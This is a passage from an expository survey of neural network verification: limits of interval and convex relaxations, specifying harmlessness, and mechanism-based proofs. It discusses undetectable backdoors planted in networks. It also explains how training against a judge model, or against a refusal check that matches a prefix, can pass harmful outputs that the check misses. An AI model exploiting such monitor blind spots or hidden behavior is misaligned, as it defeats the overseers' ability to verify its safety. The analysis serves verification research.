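This weakens the idea that randomness alone makes verification easy. But the network still starts as an encoded logic puzzle, and Soltanalian explicitly doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard. Certified training tends to make networks easier to verify, and no theorem rules out that it could do so for most useful tasks.

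### What interval bounds can and cannot prove

A developer can choose a network on which a fast but imprecise method works. Two theorems about interval bound propagation (IBP) seem to conflict on whether such networks can do useful tasks.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider three inputs, −2, 0 and 2, where the output should be negative, positive and negative. The points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust at each of them for every radius below 1. The network

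1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = 1 − |x|

achieves this. But on the interval from −r to r, IBP lets both ReLUs equal r at once and gives a lower limit of 1 − 2r. It therefore certifies the middle point only for radii below ½.

Mirman and colleagues proved that no ReLU network allows IBP to certify all three points at every radius below 1. If one did, it would have to output 0 at both −1 and 1, by continuity. They show that whenever a ReLU network gives the same output at two different inputs, IBP's range for some interval strictly between them includes that output. At some radius below 1, the range for the middle point therefore includes 0, so IBP cannot certify that point.

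By contrast, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function and whose IBP bounds on any box are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum there.

The theorems are compatible because the second allows a small error. In the three-point example, the network

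1 − ReLU(100x − 99) − ReLU(−100x − 99)

stays at 1 until x is within 0.01 of −1 or 1, then falls steeply. IBP certifies its middle point for every radius below 0.995. Replacing 100 and 99 with 1,000 and 999 raises this to 0.9995. Some network works for any chosen radius below 1, but no single network works for all of them.

The positive theorem depends on the choice of network, because networks that compute the same function can have different IBP bounds. For example, 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) are equal for every x. For x between 0 and 2, their outputs lie between 0 and 1, but IBP gives [−1, 2] for the first network and [0, 1] for the second, whose outer ReLU removes the negative values. Baader and colleagues use the same kind of clipping in their proof. They cut the function into thin horizontal slices and build each slice from small bumps on a grid, clipped so that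 the errors can't accumulate. With ten steps for each of an image's 784 pixels, the grid would have about 10⁷⁸⁴ cells. The theorem doesn't guarantee a network of practical size or give a method for training one.

Mirman and colleagues suggest that their result explains the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. The three-point theorem is weak evidence, since it matters only when the required radius is almost half the distance between examples of different classes. Their result for networks with one hidden layer is more restrictive. If nine points with alternating classes lie 2 apart, IBP can't certify any network with one hidden layer at a radius of ½ around all of them. But they also cite a proof that two hidden layers are enough for approximate certification, and the networks that people certify usually have more than two. Network size and training seem more likely to explain most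 of the gap.

### Tighter relaxations have limits too

When x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the larger of them, max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y), has a maximum of 1. IBP gives an upper bound of 2 because it lets y and the ReLU both equal 1. The best linear relaxation that treats each neuron separately gives 1.5. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that rewriting the network can't fully solve this, because no ReLU network that computes max(x, y) makes such a relaxation exact on every box of inputs. Tighter relaxations do help with functions of one input. They can be exact for some network that computes |x|, while IBP can't be exact for any.

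*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) studies relaxations that consider several neurons together. These can bound max(x, y) exactly, but they can't do so for some other networks because they use convex sets, which contain every point on the line between any two of their points. If a layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the midpoint (1, 1), a convex set that contains the two outputs must also contain the midpoint. In the paper's example, the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. Its true minimum over the layer's possible outputs is 1, but the relaxation allows 0, the value at the midpoint.

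Considering several layers together doesn't remove the problem. Mao and colleagues can construct a network that makes the error as large as they like for any method that covers only a fixed fraction of the layers at a time, however large that fraction is. They checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

They also give two ways to recover exact bounds. One adds neurons that clip the output to its true range, but this requires already knowing the range. The other splits the inputs into enough cases, as branch and bound does.

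### Hidden behavior

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved, in work that Wurm discusses, that under standard cryptographic assumptions some networks contain hidden behavior that no efficient examination can detect. The proof concerns networks deliberately built to hide something, and doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. It also doesn't affect properties that a constraint guarantees. For example, a network that obeys the sign rule for monotonicity is monotonic no matter who built it.

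### What would a proof of harmlessness prove?

A better verifier can't help with a property that nobody can write as a formal predicate over text, which is a rule that returns true or false for each text. Honesty can't be written this way because it depends on what the speaker believes. The same sentence, "The museum is open on Monday", may be true, an honest mistake or a lie. Harmlessness depends on who reads the text and what they do with it. For example, a list of signs that a house is empty is useful to both a neighbor keeping watch and a burglar.

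Adding context to the specification would help, but someone would have to write a mathematical description of people's intentions and the consequences of their actions. People also disagree about what counts as harm, even when they agree on the facts. Image classification has a milder form of this problem. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying a classification as correct would require access to the right answer while the model is running, and no current method comes close to providing that.

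Developers can get a formal specification by using a second model as a judge. VNN-LIB 2.0, the specification language that Ladner and colleagues describe for the 2026 verification competition, allows several networks in one specification. A developer could use it to require that a judge network classify every output of another network as harmless, at least for networks small enough to verify. A proof that the requirement holds would not rule out harmful outputs that the judge misclassifies.

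The judge's mistakes matter more under this kind of specification than in ordinary monitoring. Suppose 2% of a model's replies are harmful and the judge wrongly approves 1% of those, so that only 0.02% of all replies are both harmful and approved. If a developer then trains the model until the judge approves everything, training may favor the harmful replies that the judge misses. In principle, every reply could be harmful and the proof would still be valid.

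Some of the fine-tuning studies in the previous section used a simpler stand-in that has the same weakness. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase from a fixed list. This rule is precise, but a reply that begins with "I'm sorry" and then gives the dangerous instructions would count as a refusal.

Even a good technical specification may fall short of the real goal. Katz and colleagues proved that the ACAS Xu networks they tested give the right advice in certain situations, such as when the other aircraft is far away. They left whether following that advice prevents collisions to future work.

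### Easier networks and narrower claims

Hardness results for ReLU networks in general needn't apply to networks designed for verification. Wurm shows that deciding whether an arbitrary ReLU network is monotonic is as hard as verification in general, but if the developer requires nonnegative weights, checking their signs is enough to show that the network is monotonic. Froese and colleagues found that the version of the Lipschitz constant that measures input changes by the sum of their absolute values is easy to compute for input convex networks. The 1-Lipschitz image classifiers described earlier have as many as 2 billion weights and provide a certificate after a single run, but the constraint makes them considerably less accurate.

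Narrowing the property can also make a proof manageable. When Katz and colleagues tested robustness around one input to an ACAS Xu network, the proof took six seconds for the smallest of five radii around that input and four hours for the largest. In the 2026 competition, the best verifier solved every ACAS Xu instance within two minutes and handled an image classifier with 138 million weights, though only for small sets of inputs. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

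Another approach is to work out how a network does its task and then base the proof on that mechanism. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on the small transformers mentioned in the first section, which pick the largest of four integers. Each has one layer, one attention head and fewer than 10,000 weights. The network attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most.

This explanation can make the proof much shorter. A proof based on the mechanism can compare a few numbers at a time and use the worst case for the rest, instead of running the network on all 16.8 million inputs. Comparing three numbers at a time, each with 64 possible values, leaves 64³, or about 262,000, combinations. The resulting bound on accuracy is lower than the true accuracy because the worst cases in separate parts of the proof may never occur together.

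Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network's mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main difficulty came from small deviations from the mechanism in the trained weights, which had no pattern that the proof could use. The bound had to allow for the worst case, in which these deviations all add up, even if they mostly canceled. Interval bounds are loose for the same reason, and the problem gets worse as networks get larger. For large language models, researchers have so far explained only parts of the mechanism that such a proof would need.
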